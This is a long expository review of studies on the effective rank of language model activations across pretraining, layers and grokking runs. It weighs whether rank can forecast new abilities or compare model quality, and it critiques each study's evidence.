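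RankMe first drops sharply as activations for different texts shrink onto a few directions. This happens while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is still increasing. RankMe then grows to two or three times its low point in the expansion phase, which Li and colleagues call "entropy-seeking". In the final, "compression-seeking" phase, RankMe falls again and the decay exponent rises, so more of the variance lies along the leading directions. The loss curve shows little sign of these changes.

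Li and colleagues link the early collapse to repetitive output. After 1,000 steps, OLMo-2-7B continued the opening of a story by repeating one word or phrase. After 920,000 steps, it wrote mostly coherent paragraphs. This is weak evidence for a link with rank, because the comparison covers seven prompts and two checkpoints very far apart in training, and a barely trained language model would probably repeat itself whatever its rank.

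The sequence looks fairly robust, since it appears in both families, in models with fewer than a billion parameters, at intermediate layers and with other collections of text. However, each curve comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the result would vary if AI2 or EleutherAI trained the same model again. The error bars only show how much it varies with the choice of texts.

Three phases may also be too few to describe a long training run. OLMo-2-7B went through further expansion and compression late in training. Li and colleagues also mention that RankMe rose with more pretraining in the OLMo-2-1B checkpoints they later fine-tuned. So a model whose RankMe is rising isn't necessarily still in its first expansion.

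### What the models learn in each phase

To find out what the models learn as rank changes, Li and colleagues measured how closely each Pythia model's predictions match those of an ∞-gram model, which is essentially a lookup table of word statistics from the training text. The ∞-gram model finds the longest string of tokens immediately before the next token that also occurs in the training text. It then predicts each possible next token in proportion to how often that token followed the string.

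The comparison uses questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For instructions $u$, a question $x$ and an answer $y$, each model gives the answer a probability $P(y \mid u, x)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The memorisation measure is the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Mem} = \rho_s\big(P_\infty(y \mid u, x),\; P_{\mathrm{LM}}(y \mid u, x)\big).$$

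The memorisation measure is high when the lookup table and the language model give high probability to the same answers. This is looser than the usual meaning of memorisation, since the model need not recite any passage. The measure also mostly concerns short phrases, as the matching string had four tokens or fewer in 72 per cent of cases and more than eight in only 1.3 per cent.

In all five Pythia models, agreement with the lookup table grew during the expansion phase, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved through both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time agreement with the lookup table levelled off, so most of the gain came during the compression phase. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range word statistics during expansion and learn to use longer context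 during compression.

The evidence is better for the first part of that conclusion than for the second. They measured agreement with short-range statistics directly, but they inferred the use of longer context from TriviaQA, and trivia questions are rarely more than a sentence or two long. The two tests also differ in format. SciQ offers four options, so a model that guesses gets a quarter right, and small improvements show up early. On TriviaQA the model has to produce the answer, and accuracy can stay near zero until the right answer becomes more likely than every alternative. A better test would vary the distance between a clue and the token it helps to predict, and keep everything else the same.

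Across checkpoints of the same model, RankMe correlated negatively with SciQ accuracy, from −0.62 for OLMo-2-1B to −0.89 for Pythia-6.9B. This is the reverse of Garrido and colleagues' rule of keeping the run with the highest RankMe. But SciQ accuracy also improved during the expansion phase, when RankMe was rising, so the relationship can't be negative throughout training. Accuracy generally rises over a run, so anything that tends to fall over the same run will correlate negatively with it. The very small p-values reported don't remove this problem, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model and so aren't independent observations.

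Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational". They didn't hold rank down during training to see whether the same abilities would still appear.

### A toy model of the phases

Li and colleagues also built a toy model that goes through similar phases. It maps each input linearly to $d$ features, then multiplies them by a weight matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. It is trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, as language models usually are, but it has only linear layers and no attention. The analysis also assumes that learning one example never changes the output for another, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

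Let $F$ be the matrix of features, with one row per example, and let $W$ be the weight matrix, with one column per token. Let $A$ be the matrix of errors, which holds the predicted probability of each token minus 1 if that token is correct and minus 0 otherwise. With learning rate $\eta$, and with a dot for the rate of change, gradient descent gives

$$\dot F = -\eta A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^\top A.$$

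It follows from these equations that $F^\top F$ and $WW^\top$ always change at the same rate. If they start equal, they stay equal, so the features and the weights share the same directions and the same singular values. Each singular value $\sigma_i$ then changes according to

$$\dot\sigma_i = -\eta\,\big(u_i^\top A\, v_i\big)\,\sigma_i,$$

where $u_i$ is that direction's pattern over examples and $v_i$ is its pattern over tokens. Growth is proportional to $\sigma_i$, so a direction that is already large tends to absorb more of what the model learns next. Frequent tokens contribute most of the early error, and the model learns them first.

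If every singular value grew at the same relative rate, effective rank would stay the same. It changes only when the term in brackets, which measures how much of the remaining error lies along each direction, differs between directions. To see how those differences develop, Li and colleagues simulated the model:

1. The features and weights of frequent tokens move apart, and the two matrices come into alignment. This corresponds to the early collapse.
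2. The model becomes more confident about the frequent tokens. Its features spread out and RankMe rises.
3. The rare tokens begin to separate. There are more tokens than dimensions, so they have to share directions that are already in use, and most of the new information goes into the largest one. After about 200 steps the larger eigenvalue grows faster than the smaller one, and RankMe falls.

Li and colleagues found that the compression in the final phase disappeared under any of three changes: making all tokens equally frequent, providing enough dimensions for every token, or replacing cross-entropy with squared error. With squared error, the features expanded steadily and then levelled off, probably because squared error gives each score a fixed target, so growth stops once the model reaches it, whereas cross-entropy can always fall a little further if the scores grow.

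Real language models have all three ingredients. Some tokens are far more common than others, and a model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens typically has only a few thousand dimensions. The ingredients are therefore a plausible cause of compression in real models, but Li and colleagues removed them only in the toy model, not in a transformer language model.

At least one of its predictions doesn't hold in Kulkarni and colleagues' language models, where the effective ranks of features and weights barely correlate. The two ranks would be equal if features and weights had the same singular values.

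The toy model also weakens the case for linking compression to longer context, because its inputs have no context and it still compresses when it learns rare tokens. The late rise on TriviaQA could have a similar cause, since many trivia answers are uncommon names, which Pythia may learn later than common words.

### What happens when directions are removed?

Correlations across checkpoints can't show which directions a model depends on. Li and colleagues tested this more directly. They sorted the directions in each model's activations by variance, removed either the top 10 or 50 or all the others, and measured accuracy on SciQ.

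| Model | Unaltered | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.866 | 0.232 | 0.324 | 0.855 | 0.859 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.884 | 0.219 | 0.317 | 0.880 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.199 | 0.326 | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

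Random guessing scores 0.25 on SciQ, so Pythia-1B is at about chance level with only its top 10 directions. OLMo-2-7B does worse than chance, which suggests that removing the other directions also biases it towards wrong options. Removing only the top 10 directions makes almost no difference to any of the models.

Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that language understanding needs the whole spectrum, or their inference that measures such as RankMe, which use all of it, are better than measures that use only the top few directions. Pythia-1B has 2,048 dimensions, so keeping the top 10 discards 99.5 per cent of them, while removing the top 10 leaves 2,038. The model might fail in the first case and succeed in the second with almost any choice of 10. Testing whether the top directions are special would require keeping 10 random directions for comparison. Performance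 on SciQ might also depend on all 2,048 directions or on only a few hundred somewhere below the top 50. Finding out which would require keeping several hundred directions or removing the weakest thousand.

The results show that the models can answer SciQ questions without the directions of highest variance. This makes effective rank a questionable guide to capability, because it weights every direction by its variance. If 2,048 eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent 1, their effective rank is about 280, and removing the top 50 raises it to about 1,190. The real spectra won't match this exactly, but the example shows that effective rank can change by more than it does in the whole expansion phase while accuracy stays the same.

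Removing 50 leading directions hardly affected performance on SciQ, which also complicates the account of compression. If models improved late in training because useful information gathered in a few leading directions, removing those directions should have hurt performance. The useful part of compression could lie further down the spectrum, or it could matter for tasks such as TriviaQA, which this experiment didn't include.

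### Inside the feed-forward layers

The main measurements above come from the end of the network. *NerVE* instead measures activations inside the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a language model's parameters. A feed-forward layer maps a token's activations to a usually larger set of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the original width. *NerVE* computes the participation ratio and the spectral entropy (the logarithm of effective rank) just before and just after the nonlinear function.

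Applying a nonlinear function usually raises the participation ratio. Take two hidden units whose values are always $t$ and $-t$. When $t$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, the four points lie on a line and the participation ratio is 1. The nonlinear function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the points become (0, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0). These no longer lie on one line, and the participation ratio rises to 1.2, even though ReLU adds no information about the input.

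*NerVE* tracked both measures while training GPT-2 models, most of them small, on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code. At each of the eight feed-forward layer widths it tested, the participation ratio before the nonlinear function rose as held-out loss fell, with correlations of −0.97 or stronger across checkpoints. After the function, the correlations ranged from −0.85 to −0.95. Correlations this strong make a long compression phase unlikely.

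This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because *NerVE* measured the hidden units of feed-forward layers over every token in a batch, whereas Li and colleagues measured the output of the last layer for one token per text. The training runs also differed greatly in length. OLMo-2-7B had seen 5 billion tokens after its first 1,000 steps, so the GPT-2 runs may have ended before any compression would have started.

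Comparing finished runs avoids the problem of two quantities drifting together over time, but the results are less consistent. In one experiment, *NerVE* replaced the steps that normally keep activations at a standard size with different constraints on the feed-forward weights. Fixing the length of the weight vectors pushed the participation ratio above 600, while limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix gave about 200. The model with the lower participation ratio predicted better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 3.00, compared with 3.12 for the other.

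The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affected which layers had more dimensions. With AdamW, the standard choice, activations in the early layers collapsed before the nonlinear function, which only partly restored their spread. Muon, a newer optimiser, kept the activations well spread before the function and gave the highest participation ratio in the middle layers. Dion raised the ratio mainly in the early layers. Muon had the best perplexity, followed by Dion and AdamW, the same order as for the participation ratio in the middle layers. Changing the optimiser changes much more than the spectrum, so these runs can't show that the extra dimensions caused the improvement.

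### A second look at Pythia

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, a separate group (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, one of the models in the first study. They measured the activations of every token in 96 long documents, except a few with extreme values, and calculated two quantities at each layer. The first is the participation ratio of the tokens around their own document's mean. The second is the squared distance between that mean and the mean of the other documents, scaled by the spread within the document.

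Song and colleagues measure how tokens within a document differ, while the RankMe curves show how texts differ from one another, so this isn't a direct replication. If every token in a document had the same activation, but that activation differed between documents, the first measure would show no spread and the second could show hundreds of directions.

Song and colleagues located the region where eight fully trained models from five families fall on these two measures, and compared it with where 156 networks with random weights fall. They then checked what share of documents fell in the trained models' region when measured in the deeper layers of Pythia-1.4B. Between training steps 256 and 512, that share jumped from almost none to the great majority.

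They interpret this as a phase transition. A share like this can jump even when the underlying quantities change smoothly, because many documents may cross the boundary at about the same time. But each layer's effect on the two measures had also depended partly on what the previous layer had done, and that dependence abruptly fell to nearly zero in the same interval.

Song and colleagues report that their within-document participation ratio changes over training in a way that resembles the early fall and rise in effective rank. This is some evidence for the collapse and expansion phases from different data and a different measure. They don't make the same comparison for the compression phase.

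### Dimensionality from layer to layer

Researchers also describe expansion and compression across the layers of a finished model, but these are separate from the phases of pretraining. The pretraining curves show how one layer changes across many checkpoints, whereas a layer profile shows how the activations change from the first layer to the last at a single checkpoint.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied how layers differ within eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer they trained a lens, a linear map that adjusts the layer's activations so that the unembedding matrix can turn them into the model's final prediction. They compared the main directions of neighbouring layers' lenses. The similarity rises over the early layers, stays fairly level and then falls,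 which divides each model into three stretches of layers.

On average, effective rank rises over about the first 20 per cent of the layers, stays stable over the next 59 per cent, and falls over the last 21 per cent. Lombardo and colleagues suggest that the early layers produce several candidates for the next token, the middle layers narrow them down, and the final layers convert the chosen token into a form that the unembedding matrix can use. In deeper models, the middle stretch is much longer, but the first and last are only slightly longer. The boundaries between stretches come from the lenses rather than from effective rank, so the change in rank is partly independent evidence that the stretches differ.

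Other layer profiles, including Chun and colleagues' for Llama 3, have a broadly similar shape. In Song and colleagues' eight trained models, the within-document participation ratio rises slightly in the early layers and then gradually declines.

A model's design can change the profile. *NerVE* compared two GPT-2 models, one with rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode word order, and one with no position encoding. In the model without position encoding, the participation ratio in the feed-forward layers dropped in the middle and later parts of the network. The model with rotary embeddings kept a higher ratio and had a lower perplexity (15.20 versus 16.78).

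Rank depends on both the layer and the training step, so researchers have to keep one fixed when they study the other. If they compared a middle layer at an early checkpoint with the last layer at a later checkpoint, they could find a fall in rank caused by the change of layer rather than by training.

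## Does a change in rank come before a new ability?

Language models can acquire an ability suddenly while the training loss falls smoothly. Developers would like advance warning, for instance so they can test for a dangerous skill in time. RankMe computed from general web text can't show which ability is coming next. Billa therefore computed it separately for each of eight tasks, and reports that RankMe changes before a model learns the hard tasks.

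### What an early warning has to do

Suppose a signal occurs at step $s$ of a training run and the ability appears at step $a$. The signal has to come first, so $s < a$, but this condition alone is easy to meet, because any signal that occurs near the start of every run comes before an ability that appears later.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets further requirements. The signal must not appear in runs where the ability never appears, so a study needs to include such runs and report how many produced a false alarm. The lead time, $a - s$, must be long enough to be useful. Forecasters should fix their rule before they see the runs used to test it. If the signal is meant to show when the ability will appear, $s$ must be earlier in runs where $a$ is earlier.

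A signal that appears without the ability following isn't necessarily a false alarm, because training may have stopped shortly before the ability would have appeared. Howe gets clearer cases by making the ability impossible to learn, either by removing the examples that teach it from the training data or by giving the model too few layers.

### Eight tasks in six small models

Billa trained six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on a mixture of eight tasks: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after division). Each task has three levels of difficulty, which makes 144 combinations of task, level and model. Billa estimates that these amount to about 48 independent observations, because the levels of one task resemble each other. He counts a task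 as acquired once the model answers at least half of the test examples correctly at three checkpoints in a row.

RankMe fell sharply for every task within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then partly recovered. For modular arithmetic, its lowest value was about 2 in all six models, although the largest has about 370 times as many parameters as the smallest. Billa suggests that this value reflects the task, since remainders repeat in a cycle and a cycle fits on a circle in two dimensions. But the models reached it thousands of steps before they could do modular arithmetic at the middle level, so the two dimensions may not have represented a circle at that point. For multiplication, the lowest value was higher in larger models.

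RankMe fell lowest near the output. In the model with 7.4 million parameters, its minimum for modular arithmetic was 10.4 in the first layer and 2.2 in the last. Billa found the same pattern in all 32 combinations of task and model that he checked. He suggests that the layers nearest the output adapt first because they receive the strongest gradients.

Billa also trained linear probes to see whether the hidden states contained the answers before the models could produce them. At the last checkpoint before the 7.4-million-parameter model learned middle-level multiplication, a probe predicted 81 per cent of the output tokens correctly, while the model got 48 per cent of the answers right. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the probe is scored on each token and the model on complete answers. If each digit of a three-digit answer has an 81 per cent chance of being right, and the errors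 are independent, the whole answer is right 53 per cent of the time.

Copying gives better evidence of hidden learning. At one checkpoint, the probe predicted 81 per cent of the tokens correctly, but the smallest model didn't copy any five-digit string correctly. If the model had been as accurate as the probe on each token, with independent errors, it would have copied about 35 per cent of the strings. However, copying is one of the easy tasks, which the models learn during or soon after the collapse, so it can't show that a fall in rank gives useful warning.

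### A perfect score on an easy test

Billa counts RankMe as a precursor if its lowest point comes before the model learns the task. For the three hard tasks (addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic) at the middle level, this was true in all six models. It was also true in all 54 cases when he trained each model with three random seeds. When he included all three levels, the rate fell to 89 per cent for the models with 25 million and 85 million parameters. The exception was probably the simplest multiplication, which those models had already learned by steps 900 and 500 respectively.

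He compared RankMe with four other measures on the smallest model, which acquired eight of the nine hard combinations:

| Measure | What it describes | Came before acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | directions in the last layer's activations | 8 of 8 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | how sharply the loss curves in its steepest direction | 8 of 8 |
| Gradient covariance rank | how many directions the gradients of different batches cover | 8 of 8 |
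| Gradient effective rank | how many directions the gradients of single examples cover | 3 of 8 |
| Local learning coefficient | how complex the loss surface is around the current weights | no distinct event |

Billa prefers RankMe because its curve is much smoother. The largest Hessian eigenvalue for modular arithmetic swung between 200 and 1,600 during the first 2,000 steps. But three quite different measures all have a perfect score on this test, which suggests that it is easy to pass.

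The training times show why it is easy:

| Task | Simplest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 800–2,000 | 2,600–5,700 | 6,900–13,000 |
| Modular arithmetic | 900–3,200 | 3,500–6,500 | 5,800–16,000 |
| Multiplication | 400–1,600 | 3,400–6,900 | 43,000–56,000 in four models |

These are the steps at which the six models acquired each task in the main runs. No model learned a hard task at the middle level before step 2,600, and RankMe always reached its lowest point by about step 1,000. A rule that always gave a warning at step 1,000 would therefore have the same perfect score without measuring anything in the model. Billa finds no precursors for easy tasks in the larger models and explains that these models learn the tasks during the collapse itself. We would see the same thing if the collapse happened at a fixed time and had no connection with any particular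 task.

The depth of the collapse doesn't help much in predicting when a model will learn a task either. Early RankMe values put an easy task and a hard task in the right order 93 per cent of the time, but anyone who knows the tasks could do the same. Billa found that RankMe didn't reliably predict which of two easy tasks, or two hard ones, a model would learn first.

In the first version of the study, from February 2026, Billa used a stricter criterion, which required changes in RankMe to correlate with later changes in performance. The rate for hard tasks was 75 to 100 per cent, and he wrote then that the work was "not a prediction tool". The two versions also define acquisition differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable, and the rise to 100 per cent isn't evidence that the signal improved.

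The order of events also depends on how we measure the ability. Billa repeated the analysis with the log-probability of the correct answer, which can improve long before accuracy does. In seven of the nine hard combinations for the 85-million-parameter model, the log-probability had made half of its eventual improvement before RankMe reached its lowest point. Accuracy was still between 0 and 15 per cent at that stage.

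Some of this early improvement comes only from learning the format. The models choose among 41 characters, so one that guesses evenly gives the right character a log-probability of $-\ln 41 = -3.7$. If it learns only that answers consist of digits, this rises to $-\ln 10 = -2.3$, 38 per cent of the way to certainty. Still, a good part of the learning seems to happen before the event that is supposed to precede it.

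### What happens when the ability never arrives?

Billa's smallest model did not learn to multiply two-digit numbers in 100,000 steps. RankMe for multiplication collapsed and recovered in this model as it did in the others, but Billa left this case out of the precursor count. The count covers only tasks that a model eventually learned, so it can't include false alarms, and this may have been one.

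It wouldn't be a clear false alarm, though, because the original run may have been too short. In another run, Billa froze the layer nearest the output for the first 1,000 steps, and the same small model learned the task at step 84,000.

The Pythia language models provide a better comparison. On seven standard sets of prompts, RankMe collapsed and recovered early in training but showed no precursor to any particular ability. Billa considers those sets too easy for the larger models, so he added a logical deduction task, in which a model must work out the order of several items from clues.

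| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest RankMe, at step 32 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| RankMe recovers | by step 1,000 | by step 1,000 |
| Accuracy on logical deduction | 28% at step 100,000, then 4% | 0% until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000, 50% at step 143,000 |

Billa treats the larger model, Pythia-2.8B, as a success for RankMe because the measure recovered about 49,000 steps before the ability appeared. But he counts the ability as present at 24 per cent accuracy, when he required 50 per cent in the small models. Pythia-2.8B reached 50 per cent only at the end of training.

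Pythia-410M had the same collapse and the same recovery, but lost most of the little ability it gained. Somebody watching RankMe at step 1,000 would have expected the same result from both models. The recovery can't serve as the signal instead of the collapse, because both models recovered. After step 1,000, RankMe for logical deduction declined gradually in both models, with no distinctive change when the larger one began to improve. Billa doesn't report how many prompts this test contains (the 26 prompts mentioned earlier are a separate set of syllogisms), so it is hard to know how much of the difference between 28 and 4 per cent is chance.

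### The same ability can appear at different times

Comparing runs that differ only in random seed is a cleaner test than comparing tasks or model sizes, because the architecture, training data and number of steps stay the same.

A model's random seed can make a large difference to its scores. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models to do addition and tested them on numbers longer than any they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the scores formed a high group and a low group, with few models in between. An ability that seems to appear at a certain size may therefore just reflect which group each model happened to fall into.

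Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation during training. They used ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model sees a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence, and has to predict the next number. The step at which models learned this varied widely with the seed. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten seeds succeeded at the two largest sizes, but some smaller models never learned it. Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt for each task, so these are very narrow abilities.

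Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause. Several attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let one token draw on earlier ones, changed abruptly when a model learned the task. The repetition task requires one head to look at the previous token and another to find the matching place in the first sequence. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint from just before the ability appeared, that checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance.

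If a change in a few heads is enough to produce a new ability, effective rank may change little. RankMe measures the spread of a whole layer's activations, and a model could begin to attend to the right token without changing that spread much. This is a guess, because Baherwani and colleagues didn't measure rank.

### Signals that come closer

Researchers have several times tested signals across seeds using grokking, the late jump from memorising the training data to generalising. The results show that a measure can pass one part of the test and fail another.

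Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, followed the effective rank of a weight matrix in 29 transformers, which all generalised, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The timing of the steepest fall in rank closely tracked the timing of generalisation, but the fall came about 900 steps later, too late for a warning. Billa's signal comes early, but its timing doesn't track when the ability appears.

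*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a measure of activations. The measure is the logarithm of effective rank, computed from covariance eigenvalues, divided by its maximum possible value. In all ten of the paper's transformer runs, it fell below about 0.61 before the model reached 99 per cent accuracy on new examples. In a layer with 128 units, a value of 0.61 would correspond to an effective rank of about 19.

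The average lead was 1,020 steps, with a 95 per cent interval of 890 to 1,140. A signal that always appeared at the same step could have such a steady lead only if the runs all generalised at nearly the same step. The researchers measured the lead up to the step where accuracy reached 99 per cent, though, so part of it may fall within the rise in accuracy.

Truong and colleagues also tried to prevent the fall in rank by mixing the activations of different inputs during training. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps, and by about 8,300 when they also kept the overall size of the weights on its usual course. The delay is stronger evidence than timing alone that the fall in rank is connected to generalisation, although mixing activations could slow learning for other reasons. Rank also fell in simpler networks without attention that never generalised. The researchers conclude that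 the fall is necessary for generalisation in their setting but not sufficient.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) compares successful and failed runs using a different measure of dimension. On this measure, the two groups diverged 100 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) before the successful runs generalised. But the failed group included models of every available width, so some of the difference may come from width. The pattern is also clearest when the runs are lined up by when they generalised, which a forecaster can't know in advance.

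A signal can look much less useful once false alarms are counted. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tracked the probabilities a model gave to correct answers and raised an alarm when a simple linear model could no longer describe how they were changing. On new seeds, the alarm sounded in four of the five runs that generalised, with a median lead of 1,068 steps. It also sounded in six of the twelve that didn't, so 40 per cent of the alarms were right. A more sensitive rule caught all five but also raised alarms in eleven of the other twelve. On another group of seeds, the original rule hardly ever raised an alarm.

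Some signals don't depend on the outcome. A detector in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026), a study of two-layer networks, fires between about epochs 11 and 25 whether or not the network later generalises. Billa's collapse may be such a signal, and only a study with enough failed runs could show otherwise.

### A test across seeds

Howe ran the kind of test that could settle this question, but for a signal other than rank. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The ability was induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by finding where the current token last appeared and predicting the token that followed it. The warning signal was an attention head in the first layer beginning to focus on the previous token, which is a known step towards induction.

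The 30 models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came first in all of them, by a median of 975 steps, and models with earlier alarms learned induction earlier (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee a useful lead. The alarm never sounded in 15 other models that couldn't learn induction.

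Howe then applied the rule unchanged to ten seeds of a wider model and ten seeds of a model trained on a new artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted window of 300 steps in all ten seeds of the wider model and in nine of the ten for the new language. In another language, where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the rule wrongly predicted the ability in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. Also requiring early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms and still gave a median lead of 1,900 steps.

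The lead got about 2.3 times longer when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, but the alarm consistently came about 84 per cent of the way to the ability. The collapse in Billa's models does not come at a consistent fraction of the way. It happens by step 1,000 at the latest, which is 38 per cent of the way to two-digit addition in his largest model and 2 per cent of the way to two-digit multiplication in the 7.4-million-parameter model.

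These results come from a single author's small models and cover one ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. In separate experiments on grokking, Howe also tried a spectral signal that needed no labels. It appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it gave false alarms on new runs. Much of what it detected was a change that Howe had made to the training.

To test RankMe in the same way, researchers could train perhaps 30 copies of one of Billa's models on a task that some copies learn late and others never learn, along with models that can't learn the task. They could use half of the seeds to choose a rule for raising an alarm, based on the lowest RankMe or the speed of its recovery, for example, then apply it unchanged to the rest. RankMe would pass if the rule raised alarms earlier in the models that learned earlier, raised no alarms in the models that couldn't learn,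 and gave more warning than the loss or a fixed step number. Billa's three seeds per model are too few for this test, and he reports only whether the collapse came first.

The Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues used already include different seeds and some failures, but their early checkpoints are too far apart to test the collapse itself. Pythia's developers saved early checkpoints only at powers of two, and in Billa's measurements RankMe reached its lowest point between steps 32 and 256. The collapse could therefore be dated only to step 32, 64, 128 or 256, which is too coarse to order ten seeds by when they collapse. Researchers could still use these runs to test slower changes in rank after step 1,000, where the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

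## Can rank tell which language model performs better?

Developers have to choose between finished models, and a measure that needs no test questions would make that easier. Two groups have linked effective rank to the quality of language models, but they took opposite views of what a low rank means. *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024) treats a large fall in rank as a sign of successful training. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that rank collapses in small models at about the time their predictions get worse.

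### A score based on falling rank

Wei and colleagues see training as a kind of noise reduction. Before training, a model's weights are random, and its activations for different tokens point in many unrelated directions. Training should organize the activations into fewer directions. Diff-eRank measures how much the number of directions falls, and a higher score should indicate a better model.

To compute it, they pass each text through the trained model and through an untrained copy, and take the last-layer activations of every token. They subtract the mean, rescale each token to length 1 and calculate the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues. If $\bar H_0$ is the average entropy over all texts for the untrained copy and $\bar H_1$ is the average for the trained model, then

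$$\text{Diff-eRank} = \exp(\bar H_0) - \exp(\bar H_1).$$

If the effective rank is 100 before training and 30 afterwards, for example, the score is 70.

Wei and colleagues tested five models from Meta's OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. On passages from Dolly-15k, a set of instructions written by people, the score rose with every increase in size, from 54 for the smallest model to 90 for the largest. Loss improved with every increase too. The score also rose with size in two other families, OpenELM and Cerebras-GPT.

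The rank score doesn't work for comparing models from different families. OpenELM-270M scores 114.8 and Cerebras-GPT-13B scores 77.8, but Cerebras-GPT-13B is more accurate on two common-sense tests, averaging 70.6 per cent against 61.8. All seven Cerebras-GPT models have lower rank scores than OpenELM-270M, although three of them are more accurate.

The trend within a family may partly reflect width, as with the vision models. Suppose an untrained model gives each token of a 200-token text an independent random direction. Its effective rank would be about 176 for OPT-125M, which has 768 hidden dimensions, and about 196 for OPT-13B, which has 5,120. The larger model would then score 20 points higher even if both had the same effective rank after training. Wei and colleagues publish only the differences between untrained and trained effective rank, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes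 from the untrained copies.

The trend also depends on the layer:

| Layer of OPT | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73.1 | 73.0 | 66.9 | 49.2 | 41.8 |
| Middle | 87.8 | 52.0 | 56.2 | 66.6 | 73.9 |
| Last | 54.4 | 76.4 | 83.0 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Wei and colleagues argue for measuring the last layer because it combines the work of all the others. That is plausible, but anyone who measured the first layer instead would conclude that better models reduce rank less.

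Comparing versions of one model removes the problem of width. Wei and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B further on Wikipedia, first until it was fully trained and then until it overfitted. The score rose from 2.140 to 2.161 and then fell to 2.156, while accuracy rose from 33.2 to 34.0 per cent and then fell to 33.6 per cent. The two move together, but the accuracies match those for OpenBookQA, which has only 500 test questions, so the model gained about four correct answers and then lost about two.

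Wei and colleagues also use effective rank to judge models that take both images and text. Their alignment score is the average of three effective ranks, for images, text and the two together, divided by the largest of the three. LLaVA-1.5 scores higher than MiniGPT-v2 and does better on most benchmarks, but with only two models, a random score would put them in the right order half the time. The alignment score would be perfect even if images and text had equal ranks but occupied completely different directions.

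### Why do small Pythia models get worse?

Some of the smaller Pythia models get worse late in pretraining, a decline researchers call saturation. Godey and colleagues measured loss on 50,000 tokens of the training text and found that it rose near the end of training in models with up to 410 million parameters. They also fitted a scaling law to the larger models. This formula predicts loss from a model's size and amount of training data, and the smaller models' final checkpoints did about 8 per cent worse than it predicted. In Pythia-160M, accuracy on SciQ fell from 79.6 per cent at the best checkpoint to 73.4 per cent at the last.

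Godey and colleagues then followed the singular values of the unembedding matrix. In the small models, these became more and more equal until the largest suddenly pulled away from the rest, at roughly the time when loss began to rise. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between the singular values' shares of their total and equal shares. For $d$ singular values with entropy $H$,

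$$D = \log d - H, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{erank}(W) = d\,e^{-D}.$$

Effective rank therefore climbs close to its maximum before it collapses. In these models, choosing the checkpoint with the highest rank would be a reasonable way to avoid the decline.

Their explanation is the softmax bottleneck. Hidden states have only $d$ dimensions, so a model's table of scores, with one row per context and one column per token, has rank at most $d$. Suppose a model has a single hidden unit, whose value is $h$, and three tokens with weights −1, 0 and 1. The tokens' scores are $-h$, 0 and $h$, so the middle token can never score higher than both of the others. Wider models have a milder form of this limit because they have far fewer dimensions than tokens.

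Godey and colleagues tested how many dimensions are enough by freezing several pretrained models and training new unembedding matrices with a limited rank. Performance worsened noticeably once the limit fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. They also built tables of next-token probabilities from four-token contexts. Approximating these tables with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but making it negligible took 10,000 to 15,000.

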